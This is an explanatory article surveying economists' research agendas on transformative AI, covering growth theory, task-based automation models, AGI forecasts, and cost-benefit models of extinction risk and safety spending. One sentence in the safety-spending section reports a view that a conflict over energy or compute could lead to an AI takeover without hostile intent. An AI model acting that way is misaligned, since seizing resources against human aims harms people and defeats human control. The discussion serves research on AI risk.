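# Research agendas since 2023 urging economists to study transformative AI

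## What transformative AI means in economics

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and faster. Since late 2023, a group of economists has argued that TAI could arrive within years and that economists should study it now. The group includes Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, Philip Trammell and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. They have modelled economies in which machines do most or all work, drawn up a research agenda of nine "Grand Challenges", and held workshops and a 2025 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Other economists expect the gains from AI to be modest or slow to come. Much of the disagreement depends on a few concepts from growth theory, and some of it on the meaning of "transformative".

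### TAI, AGI and full automation

Economists usually start from a definition that Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which describes transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) add that the change would take far less time than those revolutions did. They also point out that the definition concerns outcomes and does not specify the technology. A system with large gaps in its abilities would still qualify if it changed the economy enough.

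Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a technology, AI that can perform every task people can. Definitions differ on whether physical work counts, sometimes within one paper. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) refers to all human tasks in its abstract but all cognitive tasks in its introduction. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses the narrower definition, requiring the system to do every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled person, so an AGI might be unable to do physical work such as laying bricks.

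Full automation means that machines can do every task used in production, including bricklaying. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds a cost condition by imagining AI and advanced robots that do everything a person can do, but more cheaply. The condition matters because a firm will not replace a worker with a robot that costs more. But Trammell and Korinek observe that if wages keep rising, even an expensive machine that can do all work eventually becomes worth buying.

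Several authors have tried to define "transformative" with a number, and their numbers differ widely. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed defining it as AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the set of human tasks changes as technology does, and that the economy has probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800.

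Others use a growth rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) follows an earlier Open Philanthropy report in setting the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year. It counts a year only if world output exceeds its previous peak by that much, so a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent, and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. The 2021 version of *Economic growth under transformative AI* mentions a forecast in which a doubling of growth rates in developed countries was enough to count as transformative.

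### Production, productivity and the labor share

A production function is a rule that relates the inputs an economy uses to the output it gets from them. Most macroeconomic models, as Baqaee and Farhi note, assume that one such function can describe a whole country. A common example is

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labor and $A$ is the level of technology. Take 27 machines and 8 workers, with $A$ equal to 1. Output is 3 × 4, or 12 units. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 24. Reaching 24 with machines alone takes eight times as many of them, 216, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it.

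Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, written as $A$ in the formula. If the same 27 machines and 8 workers make 12.24 units next year, TFP has grown by 2 percent. Economists usually attribute such a gain to better technology or organisation, since the inputs did not change.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define TAI by this measure in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a writer on technology and management, reports it, TAI is AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. According to the agenda, this could happen through new goods and production processes, a sudden abundance of cognitive labor, or new kinds of economic organisation. If the historical average is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. A more productive economy also invests in more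 machines, so in the formula above output per worker grows one and a half times as fast as TFP in the long run, or 4.5 to 7.5 percent a year. That would be very fast by modern standards but far below 30 percent, so two economists can both expect TAI and still disagree about "explosive growth".

The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the small economy with 27 machines, one more worker would add about one unit of output, so competition among employers sets the wage at about one unit. The 8 workers earn 8 of the 12 units, a labor share of two thirds. With 216 machines the wage is 2 and the workers earn 16 of the 24 units, which is still two thirds. Real economies have looked rather like this. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor observed that the growth rate of output per person and the labor share were both roughly constant, and growth theorists have built their models around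 these "Kaldor facts" ever since. Trammell and Korinek put the pace of improvement in the developed world at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. They also point out that constant growth is the exception over a longer span, because growth accelerated when industry began.

### The elasticity of substitution

The labor share stayed at two thirds in that example because the formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. This elasticity measures how easily one input or task can replace another, and small differences in it have large consequences once one input becomes very plentiful.

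A hypothetical industry has two equally important tasks, designing drugs and testing them on patients. It initially does one unit of each and produces one unit of output. AI then multiplies design work by a hundred, and later by ten thousand, while testing stays at one unit. The table gives the resulting output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Design work × 100 | Design work × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
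| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however good the design software becomes. Testing is a bottleneck, or "weak link", meaning an input whose continued scarcity limits total output. With an elasticity of 2, abundant design can largely make up for scarce testing, so output keeps rising.

Trammell and Korinek, citing the empirical literature, put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole at no more than one. Capital accumulates as the economy grows but labor does not, so labor is the scarce input, and lasting growth has required technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek therefore call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. This definition doesn't depend on tasks or a growth threshold.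 It is useful because it specifies the mechanism, but a capability test can't show whether AI meets it. An AI system might pass every professional exam without changing the elasticity if the remaining work was essential and hard to automate.

### Tasks instead of jobs

To ask what happens as machines take over more work, economists mostly use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by labor or by capital. The approach goes back to Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation and to the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo from 2016 onward. Korinek and Suh write it this way:

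$$Y = A\left(\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $y(i)$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, $\Phi$ describes how many tasks there are at each level of complexity, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The integral adds up all the tasks, and when $\sigma$ is below one, a shortfall in any of them can limit total output. Korinek and Suh order the tasks by complexity and set a frontier beyond which only people can do the work, while either machines or people can do the simpler tasks. Progress in AI moves the frontier outward, and full automation arrives when it passes the most complex task that people do.

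Zeira's original model implied that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as automation spread, but for most of the twentieth century they did not. Acemoglu and Restrepo offered a possible explanation. If new tasks for people appear as quickly as old ones are automated, the automated fraction of tasks stays constant, and so do the income shares. Korinek and Suh do not dispute that new occupations appear, but they doubt that this protects labor indefinitely. They define tasks much more narrowly than a job description does. The new job of prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before, so a machine that had already mastered those tasks could do the job as soon as it appeared.

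In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones found another way to reconcile automation with the Kaldor facts. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one and let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In their simulation, the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them and spend the rest of their money on the few things that still require human labor. William Baumol described the same pattern, now called the cost disease, in 1967, when he argued that sectors that improve slowly become a larger part of the economy. The simulation assumes that automation is the only form of technical progress, which Aghion, Jones and Jones consider too extreme. Even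 so, it shows why an economy that has automated 99 percent of its tasks may behave quite differently from one that has automated all of them.

### Where new ideas come from

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones set out in 1995, attributes growth in $A$ to research and holds that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that when research input grows by 1 percent a year, TFP grows by about 0.32 percent. Research effort must then grow about 3 percent a year to sustain TFP growth of 1 percent, and by the time TFP has doubled, the effort must be almost nine times as large. A one-off doubling of the number of researchers would eventually raise the level of technology by about a quarter and then have no further effect. Lasting growth therefore depends on ever more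 research input, which depends on population growth as long as research needs people. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because it explains the discoveries but takes population growth as given. If machines could do the research, the economy could expand its research effort by investing, and population would no longer limit growth.

### Economics before and after ChatGPT

Most of these tools predate the current agendas. In 2017 the NBER held a conference on the economics of AI, which led to the volume *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). Machine learning was then good at narrow jobs such as recognising images or forecasting demand. According to the NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference summary, the editors' own contribution interpreted recent AI as an improvement in prediction technology. The natural questions were how better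 predictions would affect decisions and how firms would reorganise to use them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) treats this work as the first of three overlapping generations of research, followed by task models of automation and then work on generative and transformative AI.

The generations overlapped a good deal. Aghion and colleagues' chapter in the same 2019 volume also covered full automation. In their model, if machines did every task in making goods, the growth rate would keep rising as technology improved. If machines also did every task in producing ideas, output would become infinite in finite time, a result best read as a sign that the model leaves out something that would prevent this. In another chapter, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined what worker-replacing AI would do to wages and unemployment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the 2017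 meeting that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there", as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. So economists had the theory of full automation by 2019, but few of them treated it as something to plan for.

That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The editors of a later essay collection on TAI, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), date "a new chapter" to that month. The first responses stayed close to the older view. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2023), published in May 2023, described large language models as tools that make workers more productive and speed up innovation, much as earlier general-purpose technologies had. In the same month Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, estimated that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In October Trammell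 and Korinek issued their survey of growth theory as an NBER working paper, though drafts had circulated since before ChatGPT.

In December 2023, the International Monetary Fund's magazine published Korinek's "Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future". In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) argues for scenario planning because nobody knows when or whether such systems will come, so governments and firms do better to test their institutions against several futures than to bet on one forecast. Korinek and Suh formally modeled the scenarios in March 2024, taking their dates for full automation from the two ends of Hinton's range.

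## The case for making transformative AI a research priority

Korinek and Suh's scenarios describe output and wages, but TAI could also change the balance of power between states, the quality of public information and what people do with their time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address all of these topics in their research agenda, which circulated as a draft in late 2024, became an NBER working paper in 2025 and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. They argue for studying TAI now and list what to study.

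### The argument for starting now

The argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and far more powerful systems may exist within a few years.
2. Institutions, skills and economic models adapt slowly.
3. The stakes are so large that TAI deserves study even if its arrival is only modestly likely.
4. Policy needs research to draw on, and research that starts after the event will come too late.

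The conclusion is that economists should put much more effort into TAI now.

Korinek cites growth in inputs as evidence of rapid progress. The computing power behind leading AI systems has grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and better algorithms get about 2.5 times as much out of it each year. Together, these make "effective" compute grow about tenfold a year. Growth in inputs is not direct evidence of economic effects, though. Alex Imas, who joined Google DeepMind to study the economics of AGI, wrote in October 2026 that AI agents' abilities had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged".

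Slow adaptation may be part of the reason to prioritise research on transformative AI. The NBER version, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, locates "the greatest risks of the coming decade" in the gap between fast technology and slow institutions. But if firms take years to reorganise around AI, economists also have more years to prepare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in the 2024 draft that exponential change tends to look slow until it is suddenly fast, so a calm period is weak evidence of how much time remains.

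Agrawal and colleagues defend the study of TAI as a "non-zero probability scenario", but that test is too weak because almost any scenario would pass it. A better case needs a rough probability, an estimate of the gains and losses, and some reason to think that research could alter them. Charles Jones tries to supply such numbers in his work on extinction risk, discussed below.

Korinek suggests that economists might do well to postpone some projects until better tools exist, because AI research tools are improving so quickly. He also thinks that economists may have only "a handful of research projects left" before machines write better papers than they do. Economists can postpone some projects and still treat transformative AI as urgent if they begin with the questions that governments must answer before it arrives.

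### When forecasters expect it

The belief that powerful AI may be close rested partly on forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Some predict when someone will announce the first "general AI system", which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as one that could outperform most people at a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast was 2062 in 2020, 2042 in 2022 and 2032 by late 2024, when forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of it arriving by 2027.

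Since then the forecast has moved both later and earlier. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 shows April 2033. By the middle of 2026 the median was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The steep fall ended around the time of the draft, and the median has stayed in the early 2030s. As time has passed, the expected wait has shrunk from about eight years to between four and five.

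Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at prediction. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. The panel's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Metaculus includes physical tasks but compares AI with most people, so neither definition is stricter in every respect. Lee also points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey of the field, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

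In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress, which gives some evidence about whose forecasts deserve more weight. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to trust the 2050 forecast less, although a forecaster who misjudged the past 18 months could still be right about the last and hardest tasks.

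Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, its economic effects would remain uncertain. Forecasters on Metaculus have also predicted how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. Their median forecast, from only 35 people, is 7.4 percent a year, which is well above today's rate but far below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth.

### The nine Grand Challenges

The agenda divides the subject into nine fields. The Japanese blog post *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (himaginary, 2025) reproduces its 21 numbered questions, and Wladawsky-Berger lists more detailed ones. The table paraphrases one question for each field.

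| Grand Challenge | A question to answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will be the main bottlenecks? |
| Invention, discovery and innovation | Which fields of research will AI change most? |
| Income distribution | How might TAI interact with social safety nets? |
| Concentration of decision-making and power | Will one AI system dominate, or will many compete? |
| Geoeconomics | How will TAI change the economics of deterrence between states? |
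| Information, communication and knowledge | What would reward people for producing reliable information? |
| AI safety and alignment | How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the benefits? |
| Meaning and well-being | Should work keep its present importance in society? |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment? |

Some of the newer work adapts economists' existing models of growth and innovation. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Benjamin Jones considers research in which AI supplies unlimited intelligence. Even then, experiments, regulatory approval and adoption take time. An AI that can do many research tasks therefore speeds up innovation more than one that is brilliant at a few, because the tasks it cannot do limit the overall pace.

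Economists can use prices and incentives to study questions of power and information that may look political. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model a country that imports AI from a few dominant suppliers. Its workers lose jobs and its consumers pay monopoly prices, so the country can end up poorer even though AI has made production more efficient. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet study what happens when AI passes on information for almost nothing. People who gather the information can no longer recover their costs, so they gather less of it, and AI then has less new information to pass on.

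Economists can also study the meaning people find in work. Korinek argues that if the satisfaction of working benefits only the worker, no policy is needed to preserve jobs, since people who enjoy work could keep working for little or no pay. The case for policy is stronger if work also benefits others, for example by keeping communities together or politics stable, or if people underestimate how much they benefit from it themselves. Even then, Korinek suggests, other institutions might provide those benefits more cheaply than jobs that machines could do.

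The abstract of the 2024 draft did not list transition dynamics among its eight areas. Its promotion to a Grand Challenge makes sense, because a society could design good institutions for a world with TAI and still have a disastrous decade getting there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest studying retraining subsidies and regulations that adapt as the technology changes.

A researcher still has to decide which of the nine fields to start with. The essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* proposes that every researcher in the field ask "Which risk is my research addressing and how?" That question would favour work on extinction or mass unemployment over, for example, another estimate of how much faster programmers write code with AI.

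### Indicators and methods

One question under economic growth is how economists could detect the early signs of a growth explosion. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposes seven groups of indicators:

- **Inputs:** compute, energy, raw materials and the number of people building AI.
- **Technology:** test scores, robots' skills, and how easily capital replaces labor.
- **Output:** productivity, GDP growth, wages and employment.
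- **Financial markets:** share prices, electricity prices and interest rates.
- **Industries:** new kinds of business, and the rate at which firms start up and fail.
- **Income distribution:** the labor share and measures of inequality.
- **International:** the prices countries get for their exports, and gaps in income per person.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't expect any single value of an indicator to mark the arrival of transformative AI. The indicators would also move at different times. Spending on compute rises before productivity does, and interest rates could react even earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today. GDP may be a poor guide. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue, as Agrawal and colleagues recount, that it misses free digital services and quality improvements, two of the main forms that gains from AI might take.

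Imas, Andrew Koh and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg propose adding a measure of how well AI agents work together, which most benchmarks leave out. In their model, agents transform firms when they become good at coordination as well as at individual skills, and wages probably change before employment does. If so, stable employment figures would be weak evidence that AI is having no effect.

The draft's proposed methods include theoretical models, measures of welfare beyond GDP, simulations with AI agents and assessments of individual tasks. For task assessments, it cites Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who studied more than 18,000 tasks and estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19 percent of US jobs. Such estimates show where AI could be used, but not whether it would help workers or replace them, which may have opposite effects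 on wages.

### Korinek's roadmap

In December 2024 Korinek described his research programme in the *NBER Reporter*. The programme has two parts, the economics of TAI and the use of AI to do economics, and he organises much of the first around which input is scarce.

Land was the scarce input before industrialisation. Populations grew until the land could feed no more people, so labor was plentiful and cheap. Industry made machines plentiful and labor scarce, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. TAI would make intelligence reproducible too. Labor would then stop being the bottleneck, and the scarce inputs might be land, raw materials and perhaps energy. Korinek argues that relative prices are what matter, and warns that housing and food could become more expensive compared with an hour of human work, contrary to the common idea that AI will make everything cheap.

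Labor also provides most people's income and takes up much of their time, so if it were no longer scarce, problems would arise that faster growth does not solve. Korinek and Stiglitz have studied ways to distribute income that do not depend on wages. A national government could in principle tax the winners and compensate the losers, but no effective mechanism exists for compensating a whole country whose exports lose their value.

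*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) covers the policy side of this programme. Its eight challenges overlap with the joint agenda on inequality, market power and political stability. They also include education, macroeconomic policy, intellectual property and the environment, none of which has its own heading among the joint agenda's nine. The lack of a heading for education is notable because schooling has long been the main route to a higher income and may raise incomes much less once machines have the same skills.

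Korinek ends by calling the alignment of AI with human values one of the most valuable subjects for research. He thinks economists are well placed to help because they can turn ideas from the social sciences into formal frameworks for guiding AI development. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek is now leading research at the AI company Anthropic and warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The job gives Korinek a better view of AI development but also ties him to a company with a stake in his conclusions.

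### Starting from the assumption that TAI exists

At the NBER's 2025 conference, Brynjolfsson asked authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. Each author then worked out what such a technology would mean for one part of the economy.

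This method can show what follows from a given technology and which facts would change the result. Its conclusions need not be dramatic, since Benjamin Jones accepted the assumption and still found that bottlenecks would slow innovation. Economists who disagree about when the technology will arrive can also check each other's reasoning in such a model, which they could not easily do with forecasts.

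One objection is that this research assumes what sceptics dispute. Many sceptics doubt that transformative AI (TAI) will exist soon or that firms could put it to full use, and results that start from its existence cannot resolve that doubt. Sixteen papers built on one assumption may also make it seem more probable, though none of them has tested it. The editors acknowledge "significant uncertainty about both the timeline and feasibility" of such advances. The objection does not invalidate the individual results, but it does mean that the case for making TAI a priority depends on separate evidence about capabilities and timelines.

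Some newer work assumes less. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from September 2026, compares modest and extreme change in a single framework. Imas, Koh and Legg define capability thresholds by their economic effects and trace how wages and firms change from one threshold to the next. Both approaches consider the path to TAI, including the possibility that progress stops partway.

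### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones's work on AI safety shows how the method can address one question from the agenda: how to balance the benefits of TAI against catastrophic risk. He began with *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In it, he asks how long society should run an advanced AI that would raise consumption by 10 percent a year but carry a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

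Jones starts from the value of a year of life. US policymakers use figures that imply about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Society should keep running the AI as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) < g$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption. At present the left side is 1 percent times 6, or 6 percent, which is less than 10. But $v(c)$ rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

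How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before $v(c)$ reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume a sharper decline, with a risk-aversion parameter $\gamma$ of 2 or more, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. With $\gamma$ equal to 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having grown 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should not start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

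Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
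| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk of extinction. Longer lives justify far more, because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life. Giving more weight to the future can also raise the acceptable risk, since future generations would benefit if AI extends lives. In one of Jones's examples, it rises above 90 percent.

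These figures compare using AI now with never using it, and Jones notes that waiting might allow time to make it safer. Tom Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause for safety research and growth from sources other than advanced AI. He finds that this other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would consider the chance of extinction worse and would therefore accept less risk than the table implies.

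### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of GDP should go to making it safer. The calculation starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of an average American's remaining life:

1. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.
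2. The danger comes in ten years, when a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30. Adjusting for this and for a 1 percent yearly discount leaves about 120 years of consumption.
3. The chance of extinction is 1 percent, so the expected loss is 1.2 years of consumption.
4. Safety work can remove at most half of the risk, so removing that half is worth 0.6 years.

Spending must also be effective. Jones assumes that devoting one full year's GDP to safety would eliminate half of the removable risk. His approximate formula for the best share of GDP to spend each year is

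$$s \approx 0.6 - \frac{1}{0.5 \times 10} = 0.4$$

where 0.5 is the effectiveness of spending and 10 is the number of years. But 40 percent of GDP is too much for the approximation to hold. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and the consumption people give up becomes more precious as they have less of it. With these effects included, the baseline numbers give

$$e^{6.93s} = 4.2\,(1-s)^2$$

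which holds when $s$ is about 0.158. That is Jones's main result, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It gives no weight to future generations, and it changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
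| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including extinction risks between zero and 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

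However, the baseline's cost is about four times its benefit. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. In Jones's model, this lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units. It uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

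With this corrected and everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero at a 1 percent risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The case for large spending therefore holds if those researchers are roughly right, but it depends on the size of the risk much more than Jones's table suggests. The abstract of the published chapter still states that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

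Other work supports his broader point that concern for people alive today can be enough to justify such spending. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher government spending against catastrophes. They consider this analysis a better guide for democracies than arguments from the welfare of distant generations, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people today. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model several AI scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* and also conclude that investment in safety is imperative. In their account, a conflict with human aims over resources such as energy or computing power is enough for an AI takeover, even if the AI is not hostile.

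These calculations don't show who should pay. An AI company that takes a risk with everyone's lives bears only a small part of the possible loss, so it has too little reason to spend on safety. Jones suggests that economists study whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and use the money for safety research.

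## How full automation could first raise wages and then collapse them

Even if advanced AI proves safe, it could leave most people with little income from work. In Korinek and Suh's model of how this might happen, automation raises wages at first because machines take over the simpler work and people concentrate on what machines cannot yet do. Beyond a certain point, more automation lowers wages. The fall can be steep and can start well before machines can do everything. Whether wages recover depends on how quickly people invest in machines and on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be.

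### Tasks ranked by computing power

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to perform each one. This ranking may not match how difficult people find the tasks. For example, clearing a table might rank above preparing a tax return if it requires more computation.

On tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital does the same amount of work as a unit of labor. The limit on how complex those tasks can be rises exponentially, as the computing power behind AI systems has, but the share of tasks within that limit, $\Phi$, need not rise smoothly. If many tasks have similar complexity, a modest advance automates them at nearly the same time.

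Every task matters equally for output, so firms spread their machines evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the rest. With total capital $K$ and total labor $L$, each automated task gets $K/\Phi$ units of capital and each remaining task gets $L/(1-\Phi)$ units of labor. Output is then

$$Y = A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{r} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

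where $r = 1 - 1/\sigma$, $A$ is the level of technology and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and Suh set below one.

### The point at which labor stops being scarce

Labor is scarce as long as each human task gets less labor than each automated task gets capital. One more worker then adds more to output than one more machine, and the wage is higher than the return on capital, which here means what a firm pays to use one unit of capital for a year. The advantage disappears when the two amounts are equal:

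$$\frac{K}{\Phi} = \frac{L}{1-\Phi} \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi = \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Past this threshold, so few tasks still need people that some workers must do tasks that machines can also do. No firm will pay these workers more than it pays for a machine doing the same work, and competition brings other workers' wages down to that level. Output is then $A(K+L)$, and automating more tasks does not raise it unless capital also grows.

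The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The elasticity is 0.5, $A$ is 1, and there are three units of capital and one of labor, so the threshold is 3/(3+1), or 75 percent. With these values the output formula reduces to $Y = 1/[\Phi^2/3 + (1-\Phi)^2]$, and the wage is $Y^2(1-\Phi)^2$.

| Automated share | Capital per automated task | Labor per human task | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
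|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It puts plentiful machines to work on tasks that were short of labor, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. Economists call this the productivity effect. Automation also pushes workers into fewer tasks, where each worker adds less to output. This is the displacement effect. The productivity effect is stronger until half the tasks are automated. From there to the threshold, the wage falls by 56 percent while output rises by a third. The wage ends at 1.00, the same as with no automation.

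The threshold depends only on the amounts of capital and labor, so workers aren't protected once automation passes it, even if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. That difficulty does affect how wages change before the threshold. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before the automated share reaches 91 percent.

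Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that today's economies are still on the rising side of the curve. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per unit of labor. When the actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises the average wage. They estimate that the share is above that level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and the decline since 1954 accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth up to 2019.

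That estimate is fragile because it depends on the units used to measure capital. The formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, apparently in dollars. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would reverse the sign of the US result, assuming the elasticity stayed at the estimated 0.92. Korinek and Suh's model avoids this problem by defining a unit of capital as the amount that does the work of one unit of labor, but nobody has measured an economy's capital this way. Autor and Kausik also point out that if the labor share fell because of market power rather than better technology, that would lower wages directly.

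### The race between automation and investment

The illustration so far has kept the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which raises wages as long as labor is scarce. If capital doubled from three units to six, the wage at 75 percent automation would be 2.56 instead of 1.00, and the threshold would rise to 86 percent.

Protecting wages takes more investment as automation advances. In the same illustration, automating one more percentage point of tasks requires about 2.5 percent more capital to keep the wage from falling when 60 percent of tasks are already automated, and about 4.4 percent more when 70 percent are.

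Korinek and Suh work out who wins this race in the long run if tasks for people never run out but become a smaller share of the total by a constant percentage each year. The outcome depends on how fast capital can grow, which in their model approaches

$$\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 18\%$$

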